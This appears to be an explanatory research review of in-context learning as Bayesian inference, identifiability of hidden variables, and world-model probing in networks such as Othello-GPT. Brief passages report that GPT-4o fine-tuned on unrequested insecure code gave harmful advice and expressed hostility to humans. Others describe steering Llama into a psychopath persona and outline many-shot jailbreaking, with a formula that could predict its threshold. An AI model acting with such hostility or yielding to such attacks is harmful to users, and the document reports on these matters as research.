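*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (Wakayama and Suzuki, 2026) divides a network's error into two parts. The Bayes gap is the squared difference between the network's prediction and the ideal one. The posterior variance is the error that remains even for the ideal predictor, because the examples don't fully identify the task. After two heads, the ideal estimate of the coin's bias is 0.72, and its posterior variance is 0.8 × 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.4)² = 0.0256. A network that estimates 0.70 has a Bayes gap of 0.0004. More training can reduce only the Bayes gap, while reducing the posterior variance requires more tosses.

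For a simplified transformer, Wakayama and Suzuki prove that the expected Bayes gap is at most of the order of

m^(−2α/d) + m/(pN) + 1/N,

leaving out logarithmic factors. N is the number of training prompts, each with its own task, p is the number of examples per prompt, m is the number of features the network computes, d is the dimension of one example and α measures how smoothly the ideal prediction depends on the examples. The first term falls as the network gets larger, and the second falls with the total number of examples. Longer prompts do not affect the third term, which falls only if training covers more tasks.

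They also show that uncertainty about the type of task shrinks exponentially with the number of examples, if each example favours the true type on average. If the coin is the 0.8 one, each toss adds an average of 0.335 to the log odds in its favour, so after 20 tosses the odds are typically around 800 to 1.

The simplified transformer averages its examples with equal weight, so their order cannot affect its output. The proof also assumes that training finds the weights with the lowest training loss. But in experiments with an ordinary GPT-2 architecture, the Bayes gap followed a similar pattern. A formula that depended on both N and p explained 91 percent of the variation in the gap, while formulas with only one of them explained 3 percent or less.

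### Few tasks or many

A network trained only on the 0.8 and 0.4 coins may later be tested on a coin that lands heads 10 percent of the time. If its prior contains only the training coins, then after 10 heads in 100 tosses it will assign almost all its posterior probability to the 0.4 coin and predict heads with probability 0.4. A predictor with a uniform prior over all biases would predict heads with probability (10 + 1)/(100 + 2) ≈ 0.108. On the training coins, however, the network would have the lower loss.

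In 2023, Raventós and colleagues tested which of these predictors a transformer learns, using linear regression tasks instead of coins. When trained on a small, fixed set of tasks, the transformer behaved like a Bayesian whose prior contained only those tasks. Above a certain number of training tasks, it behaved more like a Bayesian with a prior over all possible tasks, and it did well on new ones. This behavior is not optimal for the training distribution, which still contained only a fixed set of tasks, so Raventós and colleagues saw it as a departure from Bayesian inference with the training tasks as the prior.

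Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, reply that the verdict changes when simplicity counts as well. They call the two candidates the memorising predictor and the generalising predictor. Memorising fits the training data better, but it has to store every task. They model a partly trained transformer as a weighted average of the two, with log odds in favour of memorising of

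γ N^(1−α) × (advantage in loss) − (cost in complexity),

where N is now the number of training steps. To estimate the complexity of each predictor, they compressed the code and data needed to run it and took the size of the result, raised to a fitted power. This has much the same form as the free energy in singular learning theory, except that the evidence grows more slowly than N.

The transformer generalises at first and later memorises, losing its ability to handle new tasks, as in the regression experiments of Carroll and colleagues. With many training tasks, memorising carries a larger complexity penalty and improves the fit less, so the switch comes much later. For example, if 1 − α is one half, doubling the complexity penalty quadruples the number of steps before the switch.

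Wurgaft and colleagues tested the model on regression, on a classification task and on drawing coloured balls from urns. With three fitted parameters per setting, it closely predicted the transformers' outputs, including for combinations of training time and task number left out of the fit. In regression it explained 97 percent of the variation on average. It also predicted that transformers trained on many tasks would still drift slowly towards memorising. Wurgaft and colleagues observed this drift, contrary to a claim by Raventós and colleagues that longer training only brings such transformers closer to generalising. Wider networks memorised more readily, which the model accounts for with a smaller complexity penalty.

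The reply depends on the freedom to choose a prior. Almost any predictor is optimal under some prior, so calling a transformer Bayesian says little if the prior was chosen to match its behaviour. Here the prior is justified because it predicts new training runs from a few parameters. But the researchers supplied the two candidate predictors themselves, so their model would not fit a network that learned a third strategy. They also fitted the model only on sequences from training tasks.

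### The martingale test

Both predictors ignore the order of the tosses. A head followed by a tail has probability 0.16 with the first coin and 0.24 with the second, and a tail followed by a head has the same probabilities. After either sequence, the next toss lands heads with probability 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.56.

Bayesian predictions must also form a martingale, which means that the expected value of the next prediction equals the current prediction. Researchers can check this without knowing the prior. Before any toss, the probability of heads is 0.6. It rises to 0.667 after a head and falls to 0.5 after a tail, so the expected prediction after one toss is 0.6 × 0.667 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6. If a model instead went from 0.6 to 0.75 after a head and to 0.5 after a tail, its expected prediction would be 0.65. That would imply that the second toss is more likely to land heads than the first,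 which is impossible if both are tosses of the same coin.

In 2024, Falck and colleagues applied this test to several large language models, found violations, and concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. Passing the test would have been only weak evidence that it is Bayesian, because a program that always predicts 0.6 passes without learning anything.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models fail such tests but argue that the failures may add little log loss relative to a Bayesian predictor. Suppose a model predicts heads with probability 0.60 after a head and a tail, and 0.52 after a tail and a head, when both answers should be 0.56. The average of the two answers is correct, and using only one of them adds about 0.005 bits of loss per prediction. Chlon and colleagues prove that the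 expected extra loss for a single order equals the extra loss of the averaged prediction plus a penalty for not averaging. The penalty is zero only if order has no effect on the probabilities of possible outcomes.

Two Qwen2.5 models received long sequences of zeros and ones. After 256 symbols, the extra loss was 0.020 bits per prediction for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.011 for the 14-billion-parameter model. Mixing 1 percent of a uniform distribution into the models' predictions before scoring prevented infinite losses.

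These losses are small, but predicting 58 percent when the correct probability is 50 percent loses only 0.020 bits, and that is a noticeable mistake after 256 observations. At that point, a standard Bayesian prediction also differs from the plain frequency of ones by less than half a percentage point, so the result can hardly distinguish Bayesian inference from counting. Shorter sequences allow a better comparison, because after a single example the plain frequency gives every unseen symbol zero probability. The Qwen models, averaged over orders, gave unseen symbols some probability and were closer to the Bayesian prediction.

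Falck and colleagues ask whether the predictions could come from exact inference about a fixed task, and Chlon and colleagues ask how much worse they are than exact inference. A model can do badly on the first question and still come fairly close to exact inference. The first question matters to someone who wants to read a belief about the task from the activations, because that belief may depend on the order of the examples even when the evidence does not. But order often carries meaning in ordinary text, so it makes sense for a model trained on such text to be sensitive to order.

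### Prompts and steering

Large models are trained on too many tasks for anyone to write down the prior, but their behaviour may still follow the form of Bayes' rule. In log odds, the rule adds the evidence to the prior. Each head adds log 2 = 0.69 to the log odds of the 0.8 coin, and each tail subtracts log 3 = 1.10. If evidence for a hypothesis accumulates steadily, its probability follows an S-shaped curve, staying close to zero for a while and then rising quickly.

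Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, looked for such curves in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They filled the prompt with up to 128 answers to yes-or-no questions, all given in the manner of a particular persona, such as a psychopath, and measured how likely the model was to answer the next question in the same manner. They combined this with activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the activations in one layer. To find the vector, they subtracted the model's average activations on one set of prompts from its average on a contrasting set. Their formula for the log odds that the model adopts the persona is

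b + γ N^(1−α) + a × m,

where b is the prior log odds, N is the number of examples and m is the strength of the steering.

Suppose b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. Without steering, the persona becomes more likely than not after 36 examples, since √36 = 6. Steering that adds 2 to the log odds reduces this to 16. The formula predicts that steering shifts the whole curve, so near the threshold a small change in steering or in the number of examples can change behaviour suddenly. Across five personas, predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. The formula could help predict how many examples are enough for many-shot jailbreaking, in which a user fills a long prompt with examples of unwanted behaviour until the model copies it.

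The experiments support the claim that the two effects add better than they support a full Bayesian interpretation. Under Bayes' rule, independent examples of equal strength would each count fully, so α would be zero. With α = 0.5, a hundred examples count as much as ten fully counted ones. Bigelow and colleagues adopt the discount because earlier work had found that predictions improve with prompt length at this kind of slower rate.

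They interpret steering as a change of prior because it shifts the log odds by the same amount whatever the prompt contains. But one more piece of evidence would have the same effect, and so would an added constant in an ordinary logistic regression. The formula also stopped fitting when steering was very strong. Steering at most layers had no clear effect, and in some models, such as phi-4-mini-instruct, it did not work at all. The formula fit best for averages over many prompts, so the fit does not establish that a model updates this way on each one.

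### Fine-tuning as evidence about an author

Fine-tuning changes the weights by continuing training on a smaller dataset. If a language model's predictions are a mixture over possible authors, a Bayesian learner would treat the new texts as evidence about which author to imitate. The update could change the model's behaviour even on subjects that the new texts don't cover.

Suppose that 1 percent of programmers are malicious. A malicious programmer hides a security flaw in half of all programs, and an ordinary one leaves a flaw in 5 percent by accident. Each flawed program multiplies the odds that its author is malicious by ten, so three from the same programmer raise the odds from 1:99 to about 10:1. If a customer had asked for a flaw for a lesson on computer security, both kinds of programmer would probably have supplied it, and the odds would hardly change.

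Betley and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples in which the assistant gave users insecure code they had not asked for, without warning them. The model then sometimes gave harmful advice or expressed hostility towards humans in conversations unrelated to programming. This did not happen when the training requests asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching, even though the answers still contained insecure code.

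Inference about an author explains both results, but gradient descent could also produce them without any inference. It strengthens whatever existing features make the training answers more probable. If the user asks for insecure code, strengthening the features for following instructions may be enough to make it more probable. If nobody asks for it, strengthening a general tendency towards harmful answers may do so with a smaller change to the weights than learning a narrow rule about programming. The two explanations differ when the learner sees the same program again. An exact copy is no further evidence about the author, but each extra pass of gradient descent over it can change the weights again.

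## When data determine the hidden variables

In most of the experiments described so far, the researchers chose the hidden variables, so they knew which beliefs to look for. For photographs or ordinary text, nobody has a list of the hidden variables, and a network might predict well using ones quite unlike those people have in mind. A hidden variable is identifiable if the distribution of the observed data determines it, up to a stated class of equivalent relabellings, such as swapping the names of two coins. If a variable is not identifiable, even a perfect predictor trained on unlimited data may represent something else instead.

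### One distribution, many explanations

Suppose that thieves come to the vault on only 5 percent of nights and never tamper with the camera. A diamond appears in 95 percent of images, the same share as when thieves came on 10 percent of nights and tampered with the camera on half of those nights. But now, whenever an image shows the diamond, the diamond is in the vault.

If the nights are independent, the images determine only one number, the frequency of an empty pedestal. This frequency is p(theft) × (1 − p(tampering | theft)), and every pair of rates that makes it 0.05 fits the data equally well.

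| Theft rate | Share of thefts with tampering | Diamond images | Probability that the diamond is there, given a diamond image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 95% | 1 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 95% | 0.947 |
| 0.20 | 0.75 | 95% | 0.842 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 95% | 0 |

In the last row, the diamond is never there and every picture of it is false. So the data are compatible with any probability from 0 to 1, and more nights of images do not narrow the range.

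Data are more informative when several observations share one hidden variable. Suppose each sequence is produced by one of the two equally common coins, which land heads with probability 0.8 and 0.4. With one toss per sequence, the data would determine only the average, 0.6, which a single coin could also produce. With two tosses, both land heads 40 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for a single coin with the same average. This rules out a single coin, but the data would fit equally well if a coin that always lands heads were used in a fifth of the sequences and a fair coin in the rest. After two heads, the probability that the coin favouring heads was used is 0.8 in the first description and 0.5 in the second.

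A third toss distinguishes the two descriptions, because three heads occur in 28.8 percent of sequences under the first and 30 percent under the second. If a learner knows that there are exactly two coins, three tosses per sequence are enough to determine both biases and how common each coin is, though the coins' names remain arbitrary. Long documents resemble long sequences of tosses, which is one reason to expect a learner to infer more about hidden causes from text than from single images from the vault.

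### Independent factors and rotation

Researchers have hoped to recover many hidden variables at once, such as an object's position, size and brightness, from unlabelled pictures. They call a representation disentangled if changing one of these variables changes only one number in it. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove that pictures alone cannot guarantee a disentangled representation.

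The simplest case has two independent factors, z₁ and z₂, each with a standard Gaussian distribution. Their joint density is proportional to exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2). It depends only on the distance from the origin, so rotating the axes leaves it unchanged. A turn of 45 degrees gives

u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2,

which are also independent standard Gaussians. If z₁ is size and z₂ is brightness, u is high for large, bright objects and v is high for large, dim ones. A program that draws u and v at random, converts them to size and brightness and then renders a picture produces exactly the same distribution of pictures as one that draws size and brightness directly. A network that represents u and v can therefore fit the pictures as well as one that represents size and brightness.

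The theorem covers any independent factors that have a probability density, even if rotating them would change their distribution. One can stretch each factor until it becomes Gaussian, rotate the result and undo the stretching. This gives infinitely many alternative sets of factors, in which every new factor depends on every old one.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets with known factors. They used six methods meant to encourage disentanglement, six settings of each method and 50 random seeds. The seed and the setting seemed to matter more than the method, and the researchers found no reliable way to identify the well-disentangled models without using the true factors. The theorem concerns arbitrary data, but *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that real data may have structure that leads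 some models to recover the true factors.

### Auxiliary variables

Independent component analysis (ICA) can recover the independent factors that produced the data if the factors are not Gaussian and the data are linear mixtures of them. For example, the values of two independent uniform factors fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees makes the coordinates dependent, because a very high value of one then rules out a very high value of the other. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) reviews the result that independence is not enough to find the factors if the mixing can be any nonlinear function.

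*Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2018) showed that the nonlinear problem becomes solvable with an auxiliary variable, another observed quantity such as the time of each recording. The factors must be independent of each other at each value of this variable, and their distributions must change with it.

Suppose z₁ has variance 1 in the morning and 4 in the afternoon, while z₂ always has variance 1. In the morning, the rotated variables u and v are independent. In the afternoon, each has variance 2.5 and their covariance is 1.5, so their correlation is 0.6. Requiring independence at both times therefore rules out the rotation.

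The method trains a classifier to distinguish real pairs of a data point x and an auxiliary value a from pairs in which a is random. With equal numbers of each, the best classifier's log odds are log p(x | a) − log p(x). If x is an invertible function of the factors z, this equals log p(z | a) − log p(z). Subtracting the log odds for two values of a cancels log p(z) and leaves a sum in which each term depends on only one factor. Researchers give the classifier the same additive form, and with enough variety in a, each of its terms must depend on a single factor. The factors are then identifiable up to their order and a separate transformation of each. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) points out that these results assume unlimited data and do not establish how many examples a real application needs.

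The vault violates the invertibility condition because a diamond in place and a theft with tampering produce the same image. Recording the day of the week would not help. If thieves came twice as often at weekends, empty pedestals would appear twice as often, but the images would still not show how many other thefts tampering had hidden.

### Agreement between networks

Other theorems concern whether two networks share a representation, whether or not it matches the world. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, studied networks whose last step has the form

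p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / sum over y′ of exp(f(x) · g(y′)).

This covers GPT-style language models. For a context x, f(x) is the list of M activations in the last hidden layer, and g(y) is a list of M weights belonging to the token y. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. In the ratio of two tokens' probabilities, the denominator cancels:

log p(y₁ | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = f(x) · (g(y₁) − g(y₀)).

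If another network gives the same probabilities, its right-hand side must be the same, so each pair of tokens gives one linear equation relating the two networks' activations. Solving for f(x) requires M pairs whose weight differences are linearly independent in both networks, which Roeder and colleagues call the diversity condition. The solution is f(x) = A f′(x), where f′ belongs to the second network and A is an invertible matrix that is the same for every context. The smallest GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens but only 768 activations per position, so there are more than enough tokens.

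A linear probe for a concept in one network then has an exact counterpart in the other, although individual units may have unrelated meanings. Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. After the best linear matching, the last layers correlated much more strongly than the earlier ones, as expected from a theorem that covers only the last layer. In networks trained on small photographs, agreement increased with the amount of data and the size of the network.

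The derivation shows that f(x) is a linear function of the next token's log-probabilities, so two contexts with the same next-token probabilities must have the same last-layer activations. Beliefs that matter only for later tokens, as in the experiments of Shai and colleagues, must therefore be elsewhere in the network. Two networks can also agree without either having found the true variables, a distinction that *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) emphasises.

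### Close predictions, different representations

Separately trained networks almost never produce identical probabilities. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that a tiny KL divergence between two networks' outputs does not guarantee similar representations. In the paper's construction, the activations for each label cluster near the direction of that label's weights. A second network has the same clusters in a different order. If the weights are large, both networks give nearly all the probability to the same label for each input, so their outputs almost match. As the length of the weight vectors rose from 3 to 18, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 nats, but the correlation between the two sets of activations, after the best linear matching, stayed at about 0.001.

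This is possible because the KL divergence weights each label by its probability. Lowering an unlikely label's probability from one in a million to one in a billion adds less than 0.00001 nats to the divergence. But it lowers the label's log-probability by 6.9, and the last layer's activations depend on log-probabilities.

Two image classifiers that Nielsen and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 showed a similar rearrangement. One placed trucks between cars and ships, and the other placed them between cars and horses. Their test losses were nearly equal, at 1.19 and 1.18, but their outputs diverged by 1.13 nats. The pair therefore shows that equally good networks can have different representations. It does not show that this can happen when their outputs are nearly identical. On synthetic data, wider networks had more similar representations and produced closer distributions, as measured by a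 distance the researchers designed for this purpose.

In a follow-up, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) tested what this means for distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher's outputs. The teacher learned to sort synthetic bird pictures into 33 classes and to encode an attribute, such as crest colour, so that a linear probe could read it. Some students minimised the KL divergence from the teacher's probabilities, while others matched its logits, the scores that the last step converts into probabilities. Matching logits gives unlikely labels as much weight as likely ones.

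| Network | Accuracy on classes | Accuracy of a linear probe for the attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91% | 92% |
| Student, KL divergence | 93% | 6% |
| Student, squared logit differences | 92% | 72% |
| Student, absolute logit differences | 92% | 75% |

Guessing would identify the attribute about 3 percent of the time, so the first student lost nearly all of this information, even though it predicted the classes slightly better than its teacher.

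Nielsen and colleagues prove that a small enough difference in logits ensures linearly similar representations. A small KL divergence also limits the difference in logits if no probability falls below some τ. However, the bound on the squared difference is 4(log τ)²/τ times the divergence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 0.00002, so this factor is at least 23 million. Yet networks trained with cross-entropy often have similar representations. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that other causes, such as the early phase of training, may contribute to this similarity.

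### Concepts behind text

A theorem about the true hidden variables behind text has to assume something about how they produce it. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, assume that a set of discrete concepts c, such as topic and sentiment, generates both the context x and the next token y. They also assume that the context is related to the next token only through these concepts. Bayes' rule then gives, for every possible c,

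log p(y | x) = log p(y | c) + log p(c | x) − log p(c | x, y).

The middle term on the right is the log of the posterior over concepts. Averaging over c, comparing pairs of tokens and solving for the activations as Roeder and colleagues did gives

f(x) ≈ A × [log p(c | x) for every c] + b,

if the contribution of the last term is negligible. The activations would then hold a posterior over concepts in logarithmic form, and this would help to explain why linear probes work.

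Neglecting that term requires that the text nearly determine the concepts and that the tokens being compared differ little in what each reveals about the concepts on its own. *Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar formula with a separate posterior for each concept. This version requires the entropy of the concepts given the context to be close to zero.

Real text meets this condition for some concepts. A paragraph usually makes its language and tense clear, but it may not show whether the writer is sincere. The 2025 paper by Liu and colleagues itself mentions intent, tone and implicit connotations as things that a sentence may not reveal. Reading a posterior off the activations would also be most useful for these uncertain concepts, because people can identify the clear ones by reading the text.

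Near-certainty creates another difficulty. Suppose English and French texts are equally common, token A has probability 0.011 in English and 0.009 in French, and token B has probability 0.010 in both. When the context raises the probability of English from 99 to 99.99 percent, the log odds of English double from 4.6 to 9.2, but the log odds of A against B rise only from 0.093 to 0.095. The last layer reflects next-token probabilities, so it cannot be a linear function of the log posterior over this whole range. The condition on the tokens prevents a contradiction because it makes the differences between tokens shrink as certainty grows, but the part of the formula that contains the posterior then shrinks too.

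The formula may still be a useful approximation outside these conditions. Liu and colleagues report results consistent with it for Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek models. In their 2026 paper, they use it to extract concepts from activations without labels. If there are more concepts than activations, many decompositions fit equally well, so they assume that only a few concepts are active in any context. They acknowledge that several sparse solutions may still fit the same activations and that some may capture noise instead of meaning.

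### Wrong models that predict well

In the vault example, one of the candidate pairs of rates was true, although the images were not enough to tell which. A model is misspecified if none of the explanations it can express is true. Such a model can predict observations well while its latent variables mean something other than their names suggest. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, discussed this problem in a 2017 post, "Latent Variables and Model Mis-specification".

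Suppose thieves come on 10 percent of nights and tamper half the time, but a model's designer has ruled out tampering. The model fits the images perfectly with a theft rate of 0.05. Its "theft" variable stands for thefts that the camera shows, and its "diamond present" variable stands for a diamond on the screen. Whenever the screen shows a diamond, the model assigns probability 1 to the diamond being there, but the diamond is missing in 5.3 percent of those cases. More images of the same kind would never reveal the mistake. A researcher could decode "diamond present" from this model without error and still learn nothing about tampering.

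*Misspecified Model Estimation and Its Impact on Predictions* (2023) describes a similar problem, in which a manager estimates workers' productivity from ratings but is wrong about the senior raters' biases. If those raters take ten points off minority workers' scores and the manager assumes they are fair, the ten points appear as lower productivity in the best-fitting model. That model still predicts the same raters' next scores correctly. The error becomes visible only when something changes, such as when a fair rater takes over.

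### Variables that the world favours

The impossibility theorem for disentanglement covers data of any kind, but the real world may favour some hidden variables over others. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues that it does and calls these variables natural abstractions. One of his examples is a tree. A simulation of every molecule in a forest could predict the forest without a separate variable for trees. Yet image networks of various designs have a unit, or a simple direction in their activations, that responds to trees. Wentworth's explanation is that most details of a tree, such as the exact positions of its molecules, have no detectable effect far away. The concept of a tree summarises the information that matters at a distance, so it is useful to many different learners.

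Wentworth and David Lorell later gave a more precise condition. A variable is a natural latent for two sets of observations if each set alone determines it and the two sets are independent once its value is known. Suppose each set determines a variable N in one network, and the sets are independent given a variable M in another network. Then M must determine N. Otherwise, even with M known, the first set would give information about N, and therefore about the second set. If N and M both satisfy both conditions, each determines the other, so the two networks' variables are the same up to relabelling.

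The identity of a coin is very nearly a natural latent for a thousand tosses of it. Either half of the tosses is enough to distinguish the 0.8 coin from the 0.4 coin almost perfectly, and the halves are independent given the coin. With only two tosses, the coin's identity is not a natural latent, because one toss is not enough to tell the coins apart reliably.

A second camera would make the diamond's presence a natural latent if both cameras were always accurate. But if any thief who tampers with the cameras alters both, the natural latent is whether the screens show a diamond, and neither image determines whether the diamond is there.

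The theorem applies to networks that already have such variables and does not guarantee that training produces them. Critics of natural abstractions also argue that which variables a learner favours depends on its built-in preferences as well as on the world. Two networks might classify ordinary trees the same way but differ on petrified trunks and plastic Christmas trees. A variable that is natural for a learner given photographs may not be natural for one given the positions of atoms.

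Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed a related idea, the Platonic representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, as networks become more capable, their representations converge towards a shared statistical model of reality, even if some networks learn from images and others from text. To test this on captioned pictures, they found each picture's nearest neighbours in a vision network and its caption's nearest neighbours in a language model, then measured how much the two lists overlapped. Better language models had more overlap with vision networks, but the highest scores were only about 0.16, where 1 would be complete agreement. They left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

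The apparent convergence also depends on how researchers measure it. Nielsen and colleagues note that Huh and colleagues found limited convergence with standard linear measures and stronger alignment when they compared nearest neighbours. This suggests that networks are becoming more similar in which things they represent as most alike, but it is weaker evidence for the linear equivalence in Roeder and colleagues' theorem. The networks' representations may also be similar because they learned from overlapping data, and captions already reflect what people choose to mention. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* suggests that identifiability could help explain the convergence, since networks that recover the same true variables up to a simple transformation must resemble each other.

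The mathematical argument for the hypothesis assumes that observations correspond one-to-one to underlying events, so that a picture and a text about the same event carry the same information. In the vault, however, two different events produce the same image. Any number of networks trained on these images could converge on one representation, and none could determine from an image whether the diamond was real.

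## Tests for world models in trained networks

When training sequences come from a board game or a street map, researchers know the hidden state behind each one. They can therefore test whether a network trained only on the sequences represents that state, even though other representations might have predicted the sequences just as well.

Researchers often say that a network that represents such a state has a world model. *MetaOthello* (2026) uses the term for any internal representation sufficient to reconstruct the latent state of the process behind the data. If a world model is meant to explain the network's behaviour, the definition must also require that the network use this representation to make its predictions.

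A variable is decodable if a probe can read it from the network's activations. The network uses the variable if changing its encoding changes the output as a change in the variable itself should. The encoding supports new tasks if a few examples are enough to teach the network another task that depends on the variable. In the vault example, a probe might detect that a thief has altered the camera. If erasing this encoding made the network predict that the screen would show an empty pedestal, the network would be using it. If the encoding supported new tasks, the network could also learn from a few examples to predict whether the owner will report a theft.

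### Othello-GPT

The best-known test uses Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so working out the current board from a list of moves takes some computation.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from the moves so far. Each of the 60 playable squares was a token. The network received no rules and no information about the board, including which squares were neighbours. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from a much smaller set of tournament games. In new games, the top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of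 the time for the random-game version and 5.17 percent for the tournament version, compared with 93.29 percent for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, the researchers removed every training game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. A network trained on the remaining games still had an error rate of only 0.02 percent.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Some probes were linear, and the others were small nonlinear networks with one hidden layer. The table gives each probe's lowest error rate across the layers probed.

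| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on tournament games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that a nonlinear probe might compute the board on its own rather than find one the network has computed. The same kind of probe failed on the untrained network, but this does not rule out the problem, because training might only have made the list of moves easier for a probe to process.

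Li and colleagues therefore edited the activations. They chose a square, for example one with a white disc, and adjusted the activations in a middle layer until the probe classified the disc as black. They repeated the adjustment in each later layer, because those layers also draw on unedited information. They then compared the N legal moves on the edited board with the network's top N predictions, counting the illegal moves it included and the legal ones it missed. The edit reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12. For boards that no legal game can produce, it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. The network could not have memorised the right answers for these boards, so this is strong evidence that it uses the encoded board.

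### Mine and yours

The linear probes had failed because the researchers trained them to predict the wrong variable. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that Othello-GPT encodes whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours").

Let t be +1 if black is to move and −1 if white is, and let m be +1 if a disc belongs to the player to move ("mine") and −1 if it belongs to the opponent ("yours"). The disc's colour is t × m, with +1 for black and −1 for white. A linear probe can add t and m but cannot multiply them, and m alone barely predicts colour because each player moves about half the time. Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" and reached 99.6 percent accuracy, compared with at most 75 percent for black,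 white and empty. Always guessing the most common colour for each square at that point in the game gives 61.8 percent.

Editing also became simpler, because adding the probe's "mine" direction to the activations was enough to change a disc's owner. This left 0.10 errors per position, about as few as the earlier method. In the two-agent experiments of Ehrlich and colleagues, however, reversing a probe did not work reliably. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, later trained seven language models of different designs on Othello and concluded that all of them had learned the board layout.

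But the network's representation of the board does not explain every prediction. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board. Late in a game, most empty squares are legal moves, so simpler rules may be enough. Editing the represented board still worked at this stage, leaving 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without an edit. The network therefore seems to use both shortcuts and the represented board.

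### Many local rules

Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, studied how the network computes the board and the legal moves, and found many rules that each cover a small part of the board. In one rule, if a player has just moved to A4 and the squares B4 and C4 are occupied, the network shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards one owner. The rule sometimes gives the wrong result, which later layers correct.

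In Othello, 1,036 patterns of discs each make a particular move legal. The researchers found 610 neurons that each responded almost exactly when one of a small set of these patterns was on the board. Three layers contained neurons that accurately detected 75 percent of the patterns. Switching off pattern neurons in the middle layers lowered the probability of the corresponding move by 1.5 percent on average and hardly affected other moves. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) extends this search by describing neurons with decision trees, which are series of yes-or-no questions about the board.

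Lin and colleagues conclude that the network probably has no single compact algorithm, though they cannot rule one out. Readers of the post objected that any algorithm might look like this in a transformer. Updating a board move by move can take 60 steps, but the network has only eight layers and cannot pass its finished board from one move to the next, so it has to run many small checks in parallel. Even an ordinary Othello program performs a long series of local checks when it runs.

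A network that uses local rules can still have a world model, because the definition concerns what the network encodes and uses, regardless of how it computes that information. But rules that are each usually right may fail together on rare boards. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) measured the total probability that Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves, which the error rate of its top prediction does not show. This probability was low for most of the game but rose to 7.1 percent by move 58. Linear probes could also distinguish legal from illegal moves, but Cao and colleagues have not yet tested whether the network uses this information.

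### Valid turns and impossible streets

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, showed that a network can predict legal next steps almost perfectly without representing the state. In their example, players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A program that always gives every column probability 1/7 stores nothing about the board, but its moves are legal in more than 99 percent of states because columns are rarely full.

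As with belief states, the difference between two states may show only in later tokens, so the researchers' metrics examine longer continuations. They count a continuation as allowed if the network gives each of its tokens a probability above 1 percent. The compression score tests whether the network allows the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state. Two distinction scores test whether, when the sequences lead to different states, the network allows the right continuations after one but not the other.

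They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions in Manhattan, based on taxi rides. Each sequence began with an origin and a destination. Some networks learned from shortest routes, some from shortest routes on maps with street lengths randomly altered to imitate traffic, and some from random walks. They also tested both versions of Othello-GPT. The last column of the table shows how many sequences stayed valid when the researchers replaced the network's choice at 10 percent of steps with the legal step to which the network gave the lowest probability. The Othello figures in the first two columns come from Li and colleagues, who used a nonlinear probe.

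| Training data | Legal next step | State decoded | Compression score | Valid with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest routes | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 6% |
| Taxi, altered street lengths | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 4% |
| Taxi, random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 100% |
| Othello, tournament games | 94.8% | 90.6% | 0.00 | 1% |
| Othello, random games | 99.99% | 98.3% | 0.98 | 99% |

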